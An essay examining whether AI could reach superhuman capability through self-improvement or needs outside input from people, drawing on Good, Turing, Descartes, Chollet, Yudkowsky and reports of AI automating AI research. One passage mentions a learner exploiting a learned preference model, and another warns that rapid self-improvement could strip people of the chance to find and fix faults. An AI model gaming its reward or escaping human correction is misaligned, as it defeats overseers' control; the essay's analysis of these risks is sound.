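# Does superhuman capability need an outside source, and would AI need humans to supply it?

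## What the question asks and what could count as an outside source

Superhuman capability means performance above that of the best humans, either on one task or across most intellectual work. Some people who think about artificial intelligence hold that no intelligence can rise far above its present level by its own efforts, so any leap needs an outside source: a better mind to imitate, a new idea, fresh data, or something that shows it its mistakes. Others hold that trying things, keeping what works and trying again is enough. A further question is whether the outside source, if AI needs one, must be humanity.

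The dispute has become practical because AI now does part of the work of building AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a November estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as earlier models gained in two, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also cautioned that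 AI cannot yet make very significant and fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV.

If such systems could one day carry on without people, years of progress might fit into months, and people would lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix faults, as Chan and colleagues warn. If they could not, progress would be limited by whatever only people can provide, which would give people some control over the process. They might not have that control, though, if a system needed only something that people had already supplied or something that nobody could withhold.

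### Superhuman, self-improving, closed

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have narrow superhuman capability, meaning that each surpasses people in a single domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, does not count either as artificial superintelligence. To qualify, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report fixes the date because better textbooks and instruments make people more capable, so "human level" changes over time. General superhuman capability in the plainer sense, performance above the best humans across most intellectual work, is a lower bar, but it still requires far more than winning at Go. Narrow cases are therefore only limited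 evidence about general capability. Chan and colleagues think AI could surpass people in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it did so generally.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, gives the classic version of the idea that machines might reach superhuman capability by themselves. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it leaves open how a machine would get that far.

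The later literature uses the terms "self-improvement" and "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Self-improvement here means improvement that a system's own outputs drive, as when a chess player gets better by studying her own games. It becomes recursive when the gains also make the system better at producing further gains, as when the player finds a better way of studying. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, defines the recursive kind in much the same way and finds that studies so far do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, calls a process recursive when a system's outputs return as inputs of the same sort, such as text, which does not require the system to become a better learner. For Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*,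 "self" means only that the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction. Teacher models, automatic checkers and critics may all take part, so a system can count as improving itself even while it receives constant correction from outside sources other than humans.

A closed system is a much stricter notion, because it receives nothing from outside after its builders have set it up. Schaul's example is a program that reads and writes mathematics. Its builders give it a stock of theorems and conjectures and a proof checker, which is software that tests whether each step of a proof is valid, and then seal it off. The program earns a point for every new valid proof, and it can store intermediate results for reuse. In time it might accumulate enough of these results to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about prime numbers, while the people outside only watched.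 Schaul argues that a learner in a closed system can master any capability if the feedback is informative and stays in line with what the observer wants, the learner's experience is broad enough, and the system has enough capacity and resources. He concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, since proofs can be checked in a way that most language can't.

The proof checker is an outside source for the program that writes the proofs, because that program does not produce the verdicts, but it is not outside the system as a whole, which included it from the start. Some of the disagreement about whether intelligence needs anything from outside arises because writers draw the system's boundary in different places, so it helps to check where the boundary is in each example.

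### Five things a learner can get from outside

Suppose a woman spends several years alone with a chess set and a rulebook. She has no teacher and no recorded games, and she has never watched anyone play.

She most obviously lacks a superior example, meaning a more capable mind, or the work of one, that she can copy. A collection of grandmaster games would save her a great deal of time. She would notice that strong players bring their king to safety early, and she could adopt the habit before she understood why it works. Without the collection, she has to discover such habits herself or go without them.

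An outside source gives a learner information when it supplies facts that she could not work out from what she already has. She could never have deduced the rules of chess from the shapes of the pieces. Once she has the rules, she needs no more information about chess itself, because which positions win and which lose follows from the rules and could be found with enough calculation. But she still has no information about chess players, and no amount of thought in her room will reveal which opening the champion of Vienna prefers. A book of games would contain some information of this kind. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives this kind of limit an exact form.

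She also needs to find out when she is wrong. Outside correction is a verdict or observation that can show a learner this and that the learner did not produce herself. For example, while playing both sides of the board, she may be sure that White's attack is winning until White is checkmated. This correction is not entirely from outside, because she applies the rules herself. If she misreads the rule on stalemate, nobody will correct her, and she will become expert at a slightly different game. She is still far better off than someone who spends years alone writing poems, because no rule decides whether a poem succeeds.

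The same rulebook gives her a goal. Tear out the page about checkmate and she would have legal moves with no reason to prefer one to another. She might take to arranging the pieces in handsome patterns, and get very good at it. Schaul makes the corresponding point about machines: feedback gives learning its direction, and without it a system only modifies itself. (Her wish to be good at chess in the first place is not in the rulebook. She brought that with her.)

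Resources are the hardest of the five to do without. She needs food, light and free time, and each further game takes another hour. An AI system needs chips, electricity and computing time. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and the length of training runs, which can take three months or more, among the things that could slow a system in improving its successors.

Whether she learned chess without an outside source depends on what counts as one. She had no superior example, but she did have information, a goal and a standard of correction, nearly all of it from one thin book, and she used resources throughout. Someone who says she taught herself and someone who says she owed everything to the book's author are describing the same few years. If resources count, the claim that a leap in ability needs something from outside is true of everyone and so is not very informative. It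 becomes worth arguing about when someone specifies which of the five is missing and why the learner could not make it for herself.

### Once or continually, from people or from anything

The rulebook and the food also differ in timing. She reads the book once, perhaps checks it now and then, and could lose it after a month without much harm, but she needs food continually. A trigger is a single outside input after which improvement continues without any more. Since every thinker uses energy, the idea of a trigger makes sense only if we set resources aside and consider the other four.

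In Good's argument, the outside input comes once, at the start. He thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought to design the first ultraintelligent machine, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Yang and colleagues hope for something similar with language models, where humans start the process and the model then acquires its own data and refines itself. A single input can still be large. If it is a large part of everything people have written, it contains the work of many generations.

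A threshold may explain why one outside input would be enough for some systems and not for others. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, draw on the mathematician John von Neumann, who began studying how a machine could reproduce itself in the late 1940s. He supposed that there is a critical size of complication. Below it, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, and the process dies out. Above it, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". An outside input that carried a system over such a threshold would act as a trigger. In a system well below the threshold, the effect of the same input would fade, and someone would have to supply it again. Von Neumann never defined the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single measure of a language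 model's complexity that could be used to locate one. They suggest instead that a system must be able to form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself, and they find no evidence that current models can. This is a hypothesis by analogy, and I would use it only as an illustration.

Continuing supply can be steady or growing, and the difference matters. Chan and colleagues borrow from economists the idea of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing used for training). A laboratory could meet this definition while keeping the same thousand researchers and the same machines for good. So a runaway acceleration could, at least on paper, depend permanently on people.

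One can consistently believe that AI will always need outside correction and that this correction need not come from people. The chess player would gain as much from the recorded games of a strong computer as from those of a grandmaster. Yang and colleagues divide the data a model can improve on into three kinds: existing collections such as web pages, books and code, which people mostly wrote; the results of the model's own actions in an environment, such as running a piece of code; and material the model generates from its own parameters. For the second kind, the feedback can come from a computer or the physical world. Chan and colleagues expect that to work quickly in AI research, where a system can test a change and observe the result, and more slowly in biology, where real-world feedback is noisier and more expensive. Whether a source counts as human can also be unclear. People wrote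 the software for proof checkers, for example, but it then checks proofs without their involvement.

### How language models and self-playing programs learn

A language model, such as the one behind Claude or ChatGPT, starts as a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of human text through it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make what the writer actually wrote more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model, partly on examples of instructions and good responses, and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may reflect which answers people preferred, or they may come from an automatic check, such as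 whether a program passes its tests. Genewein and colleagues observe that over the past year these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power. The parameters stay fixed after training.

Pretraining gives a model examples and information from people, many of whom know more than the model does about their subject, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks gives it correction from a machine. Schaul thinks that neither prediction nor human preference could drive a closed system. Prediction cannot take a model beyond the text it learned from, and it fits poorly with what people later want the model to do. Preferences come from people, so a system that keeps collecting them is not closed. Developers can train a second model on those preferences to replace the human judges, but the learner may then find ways to exploit the second model, whose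 judgments also become unreliable on unfamiliar material.

Self-play does not use the text. A program receives the rules of a game and plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The training procedure uses the results to favour choices that led to wins, and the improved program plays the next round. Only computing time limits the number of games. Schaul reduces the feedback to the question "who won?", and the rules determine the answer. The woman with the chess set was doing this by hand, and AlphaGo Zero did it in Go, without human games to copy, until it surpassed every human player. It had the same advantages she had, since its builders had given it the rules and the goal and kept paying for the machines. Few activities outside games have rules that determine who won.

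Some people argue that no intelligence can get far beyond its present level unless something outside it supplies what it lacks, whether that is a better mind to copy, a new idea, fresh data or a correction. Others reply that trial, selection and feedback are enough, without a superior mind at any stage. A narrower view is that AI in particular depends on people for its examples, its goals and much of its correction, and would stall without them.

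## The case that a leap in intelligence needs something from outside

The argument that no intelligence can rise far by itself has no standard text. Parts of it appear in Plato and Descartes, in the early debate about whether computers could think, and in recent essays against the idea of an intelligence explosion. At its strongest it runs roughly as follows:

1. To rise far above its present level, a system must find improvements to itself, and it must recognise them as improvements.
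2. A closed system has only its own abilities to do this with.
3. The improvements that a system can find and recognise with its own abilities soon run out, and together they amount to a modest gain.
4. So anything beyond that modest gain depends on something that the system cannot produce for itself.

Conclusion: a leap in intelligence needs an outside source.

This version leaves resources aside and allows a system to make some progress alone. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is nearly a definition of a closed system, but each improvement leaves the system more capable than before. The third premise therefore has to rule out that each gain makes enough further gains possible, and most of the disagreement is about that.

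### Whether the greater can come from the less

A blunter argument is that no gain is possible at all. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collects objections to the idea that software could keep improving itself. One is that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. He gives a short proof by contradiction. If a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites its own code until it can, then the rewriting was part of solving the problem. The program could therefore solve it all along, which contradicts the starting assumption.

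The proof does not distinguish being able to solve a problem from being able to become capable of solving it. By that reasoning, the woman alone with her chess set was already a strong player on the day she opened the box, because she could become one. We could define "capable" that way, but then a system's present level would include everything it could ever turn itself into, and the proof puts no limit on how much that is. Yampolskiy also considers the matter unsettled, and says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

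He also mentions the idea that intelligence is like a physical resource, so that getting more of it from less would be like building a perpetual motion machine. Physicists have good evidence that energy is conserved, but nobody has shown anything similar for intelligence, and ordinary cases count against it. For example, a teacher who explains long division to thirty children doesn't lose any of her own knowledge of it.

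René Descartes gives the classic statement of the underlying principle in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641): a cause must contain at least as much reality or perfection as its effect. He uses it in a proof that God exists. He finds in his mind the idea of an infinite and supremely perfect being, reasons that a finite thinker could not have made up this idea, and concludes that an infinite being put it there. He then considers an objection. His knowledge is growing, and he sees nothing to stop it from growing forever, so perhaps he has all of God's perfections in potential form, and that potential was enough to produce the idea.

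He rejects this for three reasons. God contains nothing merely potential, whereas gradual growth is a sure sign of imperfection. Knowledge that grows for ever never becomes infinite, because there is always room for more. And potential being is strictly nothing, so it cannot cause anything. The first two reasons are about the gap between the finite and the infinite, so they do not apply to a leap from one finite level to another. The third is more relevant, because an ability that a system does not yet have cannot produce itself. But the system also has actual abilities, such as practising and comparing results, and those may be enough to produce the new one.

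Descartes's scale ranks an infinite substance above a finite one, and a substance above its properties, so a quick thinker and a slow one seem to rank equally. He also says it would be far harder for a thinking thing to emerge out of nothing than to acquire the knowledge it lacks, since knowledge only adds something to a thing that already exists. So one can accept his principle and still think that a mediocre mind could become, or make, a brilliant one.

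The everyday version of the principle is that a creation falls short of its creator. Kevin Kelly notes in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, on his website The Technium, that this feels natural because puppets don't breathe and statues don't reproduce. But the essay also gives counterexamples. Schoolchildren use calculators that are thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be, and programmers who were not chess masters wrote the program that beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced human minds. If any of these cases is sound, there is no general law that the greater cannot come from the less, and a defender of the argument has to say what a particular system lacks and why it cannot get it by itself.

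### Recognising an improvement

A system trying to become more intelligent might be unable to tell which changes are improvements. This is an old puzzle. In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), after failing several times to define virtue, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something when he knows nothing of its nature, and how he would know it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which a man has no need to search for what he knows, and cannot search for what he doesn't know because he doesn't know what to look for.

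A system trying to become more intelligent seems to be in Meno's position, because it would have to judge intelligence above its own level. Yampolskiy calls this an unsolved problem. He adds that most changes are trade-offs. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, it is unclear which is the improvement. Small faults that do no immediate harm are hard to detect and may build up over many generations of the software until something breaks.

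The puzzle has an answer whenever someone can state a test before finding something that passes it. Alan Turing's discussion of random search includes an example, the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still check any candidate, and she will know she has finished when she reaches 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. A judge can also be much worse at a task than the people she judges. For example, a passenger who cannot drive can tell which of two taxi drivers gets her to the station sooner.

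Meno's puzzle is still a problem where nobody has such a test. A person with a mediocre understanding of justice may prefer the worse of two theories because it suits her mistakes, and more thought of the same quality may only make her more confident. The argument is right that she needs outside correction, but this could come from either a wiser person or an event that her theory failed to predict.

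### Lovelace's remark and Turing's atomic pile

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, originates nothing and can only do what people know how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answers that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more, but that this does not show more was impossible. He also doubts that people are so different, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from what a teacher taught them or result from following well-known general principles.

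Turing thinks much of the resistance comes from the mistaken assumption that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact. People who assume this see no merit in merely working the consequences out. The woman with the chess set gained a great deal by working things out, even though in a sense the rulebook already contained what she found.

Turing suggests that a machine given an idea may respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or it may be like an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below a certain size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile. Turing suggests that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish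 proportion are supercritical and may answer one idea with a whole theory. He thinks animals' minds are very definitely subcritical, and he asks whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

Turing gives no formula, but his description leads to one. Let each idea lead on average to *k* further ideas. One injected idea then leads to *k* ideas at the first step, *k*² at the second, and so on, and the total, including the injected idea, is

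*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying the series by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kS* = *S* − 1 and *S* = 1/(1 − *k*). This works only when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5, one injected idea yields 2 ideas in total. At 0.9 it yields 10, and at 0.99 it yields 100. The mind then produces no more ideas until someone injects another, so its output over a year is proportional to the number of ideas it receives. When *k* is above 1, each step brings more ideas than the last, the sum has no limit, and thinking can continue without further injections.

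A supercritical mind's ideas can still die out, because *k* is only an average. For example, if each idea has a 60% chance of leading to two more and a 40% chance of leading nowhere, *k* is 1.2, which is above the threshold. An idea's line dies out if the idea leads nowhere, or if it leads to two ideas whose lines both die out. The chance of dying out, *q*, therefore satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², and the relevant solution is two thirds. So the line from a single idea would usually die out, but if the mind started with ten separate ideas, the chance that all ten lines would die out is less than 2%.

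We can use the formula to state the third premise of the argument more exactly, as the claim that *k* is below 1 for a closed system. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper has a fitting example. A program that rewrites other programs to make them faster might, when applied to its own code, speed itself up by perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, then stop improving after a few more.

But shrinking gains are not enough to prove the premise. Yampolskiy (2017) makes this point in *The Singularity May Be Near* against the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had argued that a system might improve itself for ever and still never pass some fixed level. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit. If successive rounds of self-improvement brought gains of those sizes, the system would eventually pass any level, though it would need more than 12,000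 rounds to reach a total of 10. Gains that each fell short of the previous one by at least some fixed proportion would guarantee a limit, but that is a much stronger claim than that the easy discoveries come first.

The opposite conclusion needs an assumption just as strong. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. As Yampolskiy notes, Chalmers's proof assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing the next generation. Whether gains grow, level off or die away depends on the system and the problem, and general reasoning about intelligence seems unable to settle it. Turing said that his own comparison was not a convincing argument, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

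The comparison also implies that the outside source need not be a superior mind. One neutron is much like another, and the size of the pile determines whether the reaction continues. Similarly, a fool's remark could set off a supercritical mind, while a subcritical one would need repeated input from even the best teacher.

### Civilisation as the outside source

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation rather than in the brain. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, would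 never have learned to read, and would have met few intellectual challenges. Chollet accepts that civilisation may eventually create artificial brains more intelligent than a single human, but he doesn't think such an AI could build one greater than itself, any more than an individual person can.

In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that recursive self-improvement is real but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He thinks this is why science as a whole has advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though its tools keep improving.

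Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He objects that most of Chollet's points would also have ruled out what humans have achieved. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet people went to the Moon. He also questions how much can be inferred from children who grow up without culture. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so there was no evolutionary pressure for brains that could manage without them. Similarly, the part of the brain that handles vision fails to develop properly without light in childhood, although much of its structure is innate. So children do depend on culture, but this doesn't show how much of intelligence culture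 supplies, or that an engineer could not design a mind without that dependence.

Yudkowsky imagines someone running simulated AI researchers at a thousand times human speed, with computers but no new physical experiments. He would expect progress to be perhaps fifty times faster. That number is a guess, and I can't see how anyone could check it by reasoning alone, but he makes a fair point that a bottleneck reduces the gain without necessarily eliminating it.

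Chollet's essay supports the argument for an outside source only for individuals. By his own account, civilisation has long been improving itself, and he names no outside source for that improvement. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that people "didn't learn from aliens". An AI system that can read most of what civilisation has written, run experiments and work alongside thousands of copies of itself is not much like a child alone in a forest. Chollet would presumably reply that such a system is part of civilisation. That is true, but it leaves open how much of the improvement the system could drive.

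Brendan Dixon, a software architect, agrees with Chollet about the limits of AI but thinks Chollet left out a question. In Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"*, Dixon asks where the first culture came from if people need a culture to use their intelligence at all. He compares this to the chicken and the egg and doesn't answer it. Supporters of intelligent design, who hold that living things have an intelligent cause, can answer that some greater intelligence must have come first.

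Asking where the first culture came from makes sense if a culture has to be complete before it is useful. But if a little culture helps a little, there need not have been a first one, just as Latin became Italian without any Latin-speaking mother having an Italian-speaking child. We can check the record of human culture and technology to see whether culture did build up in small steps.

### Whether the source must be superior

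The conclusion that a leap needs an outside source leaves open how capable the source must be. If the source has to be at least as capable as the system becomes, humans cannot be the source of general superhuman capability, because they don't have it. Human abilities would also need a source at least as great, which would need a source of its own, and so on without end. Descartes met this regress in his own argument and held that the chain of causes must end in God, who is the cause of his own existence.

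A more modest requirement is that the source be above the learner's present level, though it need not be above the level the learner finally reaches. Human writing is far above an untrained language model and can raise it a long way. By this reasoning, though, human writing can't raise the model past the people who wrote it, so the step to superhuman capability would still have no source.

Several sources together might do what none could do alone. Descartes also considers this, asking whether various causes each gave him the idea of one of God's perfections. He rejects it because the unity of those perfections is itself one of them, but that reason doesn't apply to finite minds. A student who learns algebra from one teacher and geometry from another may see something that neither of them saw, and Descartes helped to found analytic geometry by combining the two subjects. But the student did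 the combining herself, and the result went beyond everything she got from outside.

The outside source might instead be less capable than the system eventually becomes. This fits the facts better, since people who play chess badly can build a program that plays it superbly. But it removes the reason for thinking that a system cannot raise its own ability. If a team of engineers can build a machine that designs machines better than they do, then a machine exactly as good as the team could presumably do the same, even when building its own successor. Anyone who claims that people can lift AI above the human level, but that human-level AI cannot lift itself, has to name something other than greater ability that the people have and the AI lacks.

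The outside source could be something different in kind, such as information. Kelly argues for this in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind, however powerful, could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because somebody has to do experiments. This argument is better than the one about levels, and it avoids the dilemma because an experiment need not be cleverer than the person who performs it.

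The outside source may not have to supply much, though. Yudkowsky uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for predicting the flips of a coin when you start out with no idea how biased it is. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. With no flips, that is one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is about two thirds. No amount of thought could replace the coin, but the coin has no intelligence and a couple of hundred flips are enough. Yudkowsky complains that people often go from saying that a learner needs some experience to saying that it needs a lot. The general argument doesn't establish how much experience a given system needs or how quickly it can get it.

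### What the defenders can reply

Someone who accepts the regress can stop it by naming a first source that needs no source of its own, such as chance. Turing recommends including a random element in a learning machine because random guesses are a useful way to search. A run of lucky accidents could in principle start an improvement that deliberate thought would never have found. But chance is not superior to anything, and a machine with a random-number generator can supply its own. If chance counts as the first source, the claim that intelligence needs something from outside would be compatible with a system improving itself indefinitely in isolation.

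The environment is a more promising first source, because it contains information that nobody put there and it corrects mistakes without understanding them. A hunter whose spear keeps missing learns from the misses without a teacher. But if the environment is the source, then the source need not be a mind, and there is no longer any reason to think that AI in particular must get what it needs from people.

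Someone who believes in a designer can still hold that the source is a mind. Kelly describes the view that a greater intelligence lies behind the universe, so that whenever something small seems to produce something greater, the greater thing really comes from that intelligence. The view is consistent, but it exempts one intelligence from the rule that every intelligence needs a source. It also gives no guidance about AI, because a greater mind that can work through cells and apes to produce people could also work through people, or through a sealed computer, to produce something more capable than people.

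The remaining reply is that the outside source adds no ability and only removes an obstacle. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates answers Meno's puzzle in a similar way, claiming that the soul is immortal, has already learned everything, and needs only to remember. To demonstrate this, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry about the side of a square with an area of eight square feet. When the boy gives up, Socrates points out that he has made progress, because he no longer thinks he knows the answer and is now willing to look for it.

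A trigger of this sort could be tiny compared with its effect, like releasing the handbrake of a car on a hill. But the defender must then admit that the system had the ability from the start and lacked only an occasion to use it, which an accident could provide as well as a teacher. Socrates is a poor example of such a trigger, because he knew the geometry and chose his questions to lead the boy to the answer. The boy would be a better example if he had lost his false confidence by measuring a badly drawn square, or by arguing with a friend who knew no more than he did.

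## The case that trial, selection and feedback are enough

People who think intelligence can rise without help from a better mind usually start with evolution. Earth had no minds four billion years ago and now has people, and biologists have found no sign that anything more intelligent than an animal helped. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers points out that evolution works without any earlier intelligence or forethought. He uses this mainly to argue that people should be able to build human-level AI, but it also counts against the principle that the greater cannot come from the less. In a footnote, he suggests evolution as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones.

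### Variation without foresight

In natural selection, offspring differ slightly from their parents, partly because of random errors in copying genes. Those whose differences suit their surroundings leave more offspring, who inherit the differences, and the next round of variation starts from there. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell applied the same pattern to knowledge and called it "blind variation and selective retention". According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, "blind" means that whatever produces the candidates has no foreknowledge of which ones will succeed. Someone who tries the keys on a stranger's key ring from left to right is searching blind, even though the order isn't random.

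Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose she has to open a lock with five dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. If the lock opens only when all five are right, there are 100,000 combinations and she will need about 50,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she can turn the first until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the second. She will then need fewer than 28 tries in all, on average, even though she is no more skilled and still guesses blindly.

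This contradicts the third premise of the argument for an outside source, that the improvements a system can find and recognise with its own abilities soon run out. A process that can only make variations, test them and keep the better ones may go on improving without getting better at any of those three things, because each gain changes the starting point for the next. The first premise also needs weaker wording. Eyes improved without any fish recognising a better one, because fish with worse eyes left fewer descendants. The second premise, that a closed system has only its own abilities, is unaffected, since the fish were not in a closed system.

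Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* treats the formula as three principles. The extra one is that transitions must be asymmetric, so that a process can settle into a stable state. In the example, the dials have to stay where she leaves them. If they slipped at random every few seconds, she would lose her gains about as quickly as she made them.

One objection is that intelligent people do not search blindly. A doctor whose patient has a fever, for example, doesn't prescribe drugs at random. *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that the knowledge guiding such a search came from earlier trial and error, and Campbell believed that all genuine increases in knowledge come about this way. On his view, a teacher saves her pupils time by passing on what other people learned slowly through trial and error, and there is no need for a first teacher who knew everything.

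Campbell's claim may be too broad to test. *Without Miracles*, though sympathetic to the claim, raises the worry that it might be true by definition. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, says that more than half a century of argument about the theory has settled nothing, perhaps because neither side defined "creativity" or "blindness". Christophe Heintz criticises Campbell for assuming that science works by blind variation and selection. But the case against the outside-source argument doesn't require all knowledge to grow this way. One clear example of blind variation and selection producing a large rise in intelligence would be enough, and evolution seems to be one.

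### Why checking can be easier than finding

Meno asked how anyone could recognise an answer she did not already have. A test solves this puzzle, but only if the test is easier to apply than the problem is to solve. If judging a proof took as much ability as writing it, a learner could recognise only the proofs she could have written herself.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Suppose someone with a pencil has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,633. She can try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 23 primes fail, and the 24th, 89, gives the answer 89 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication.

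The gap widens quickly with larger numbers. If the two factors are ten-digit primes, the same method takes more than 50 million divisions, which would take over 95 years at one a minute without sleep. Checking the answer still takes only one long multiplication, which a child could do in an afternoon. Mathematicians have much faster methods, but none known for ordinary computers makes finding factors nearly as easy as multiplying.

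So the child can recognise an answer she could not have found in her lifetime. If, for example, a fast machine or a large number of people guessing can supply the candidates, her modest ability to check them is enough to pick out the right one without help from anyone cleverer.

Trial and error can fail even when answers are easy to check. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, mentions the problem of reversing a hash function, a procedure that turns a file or message into a short string of characters. Anyone can quickly check whether a message produces a given string, but for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to find a message that does. Blind search gets far only where partly right answers do better than wrong ones, and here a near miss looks no different from a wild guess.

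The test also has to be very accurate if good candidates are rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 random changes to a program improves it, and that a test gives the right verdict 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, the test will probably pass the one real improvement, but it will also pass about ten others. A system that kept everything that passed would mostly keep useless or harmful changes. A second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors would reduce this to about one false improvement for every ten real ones. Running the same test again might not help, because it could repeat the same mistakes. A system that judges its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes in this way, which is a good reason to want outside correction.

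### Beyond the human level

Evolution shows at most that a process without a mind can reach the human level. To argue that AI could go higher, Chalmers relies on the idea of an "extendible method", a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says sexual reproduction isn't one, because doing it better would not produce genius babies. Copying a human brain in software might not be one either, since a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. But almost every program written so far could be improved in several ways, and people can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers argues that if people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to use that method to go further.

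This argument fails if human intelligence is near the maximum, but AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that it is. People have already reached the limit on some tasks. A careful adult plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, so no superintelligence could do better. Most people would agree that we have not reached the limit in Go or medicine. Brains also had to run on the food a person could find and fit in a head small enough for birth, constraints that do not apply to machines.

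AI Impacts also quotes a comparison of the hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at some hundreds of metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about a million times faster. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse. These figures describe components, and a chip's cycle does not do the same amount of work as a neuron's firing, so they do not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. The advantage in copying is easier to accept, because an engineer can copy a trained program onto every available machine, while a surgeon with twenty years of training cannot pass her skill to a colleague overnight.

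Something can be physically possible and still be out of reach. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as Niagara's did over the last ten minutes. We know that motion is possible because it just happened, but nobody could reproduce it. AI Impacts sees no similar obstacle to building superhuman AI, since nobody needs to reproduce a particular mind in every detail. That seems right, but it removes one reason for pessimism without showing how to build such an AI.

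In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that we misjudge the scale of intelligence because we only ever deal with other people. He places the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, a little to the right of the chimpanzee, on a line that continues far beyond them. His reason is that the two men have the same kind of brain with the same parts. That brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and it needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be much further to the right. The line has no units, so neither could settle the matter by measuring. Yudkowsky is right that the brains are similar, but a small difference in design can make a large difference in what someone achieves. That may help his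 case, because it suggests that a few more changes of the same size could matter a great deal.

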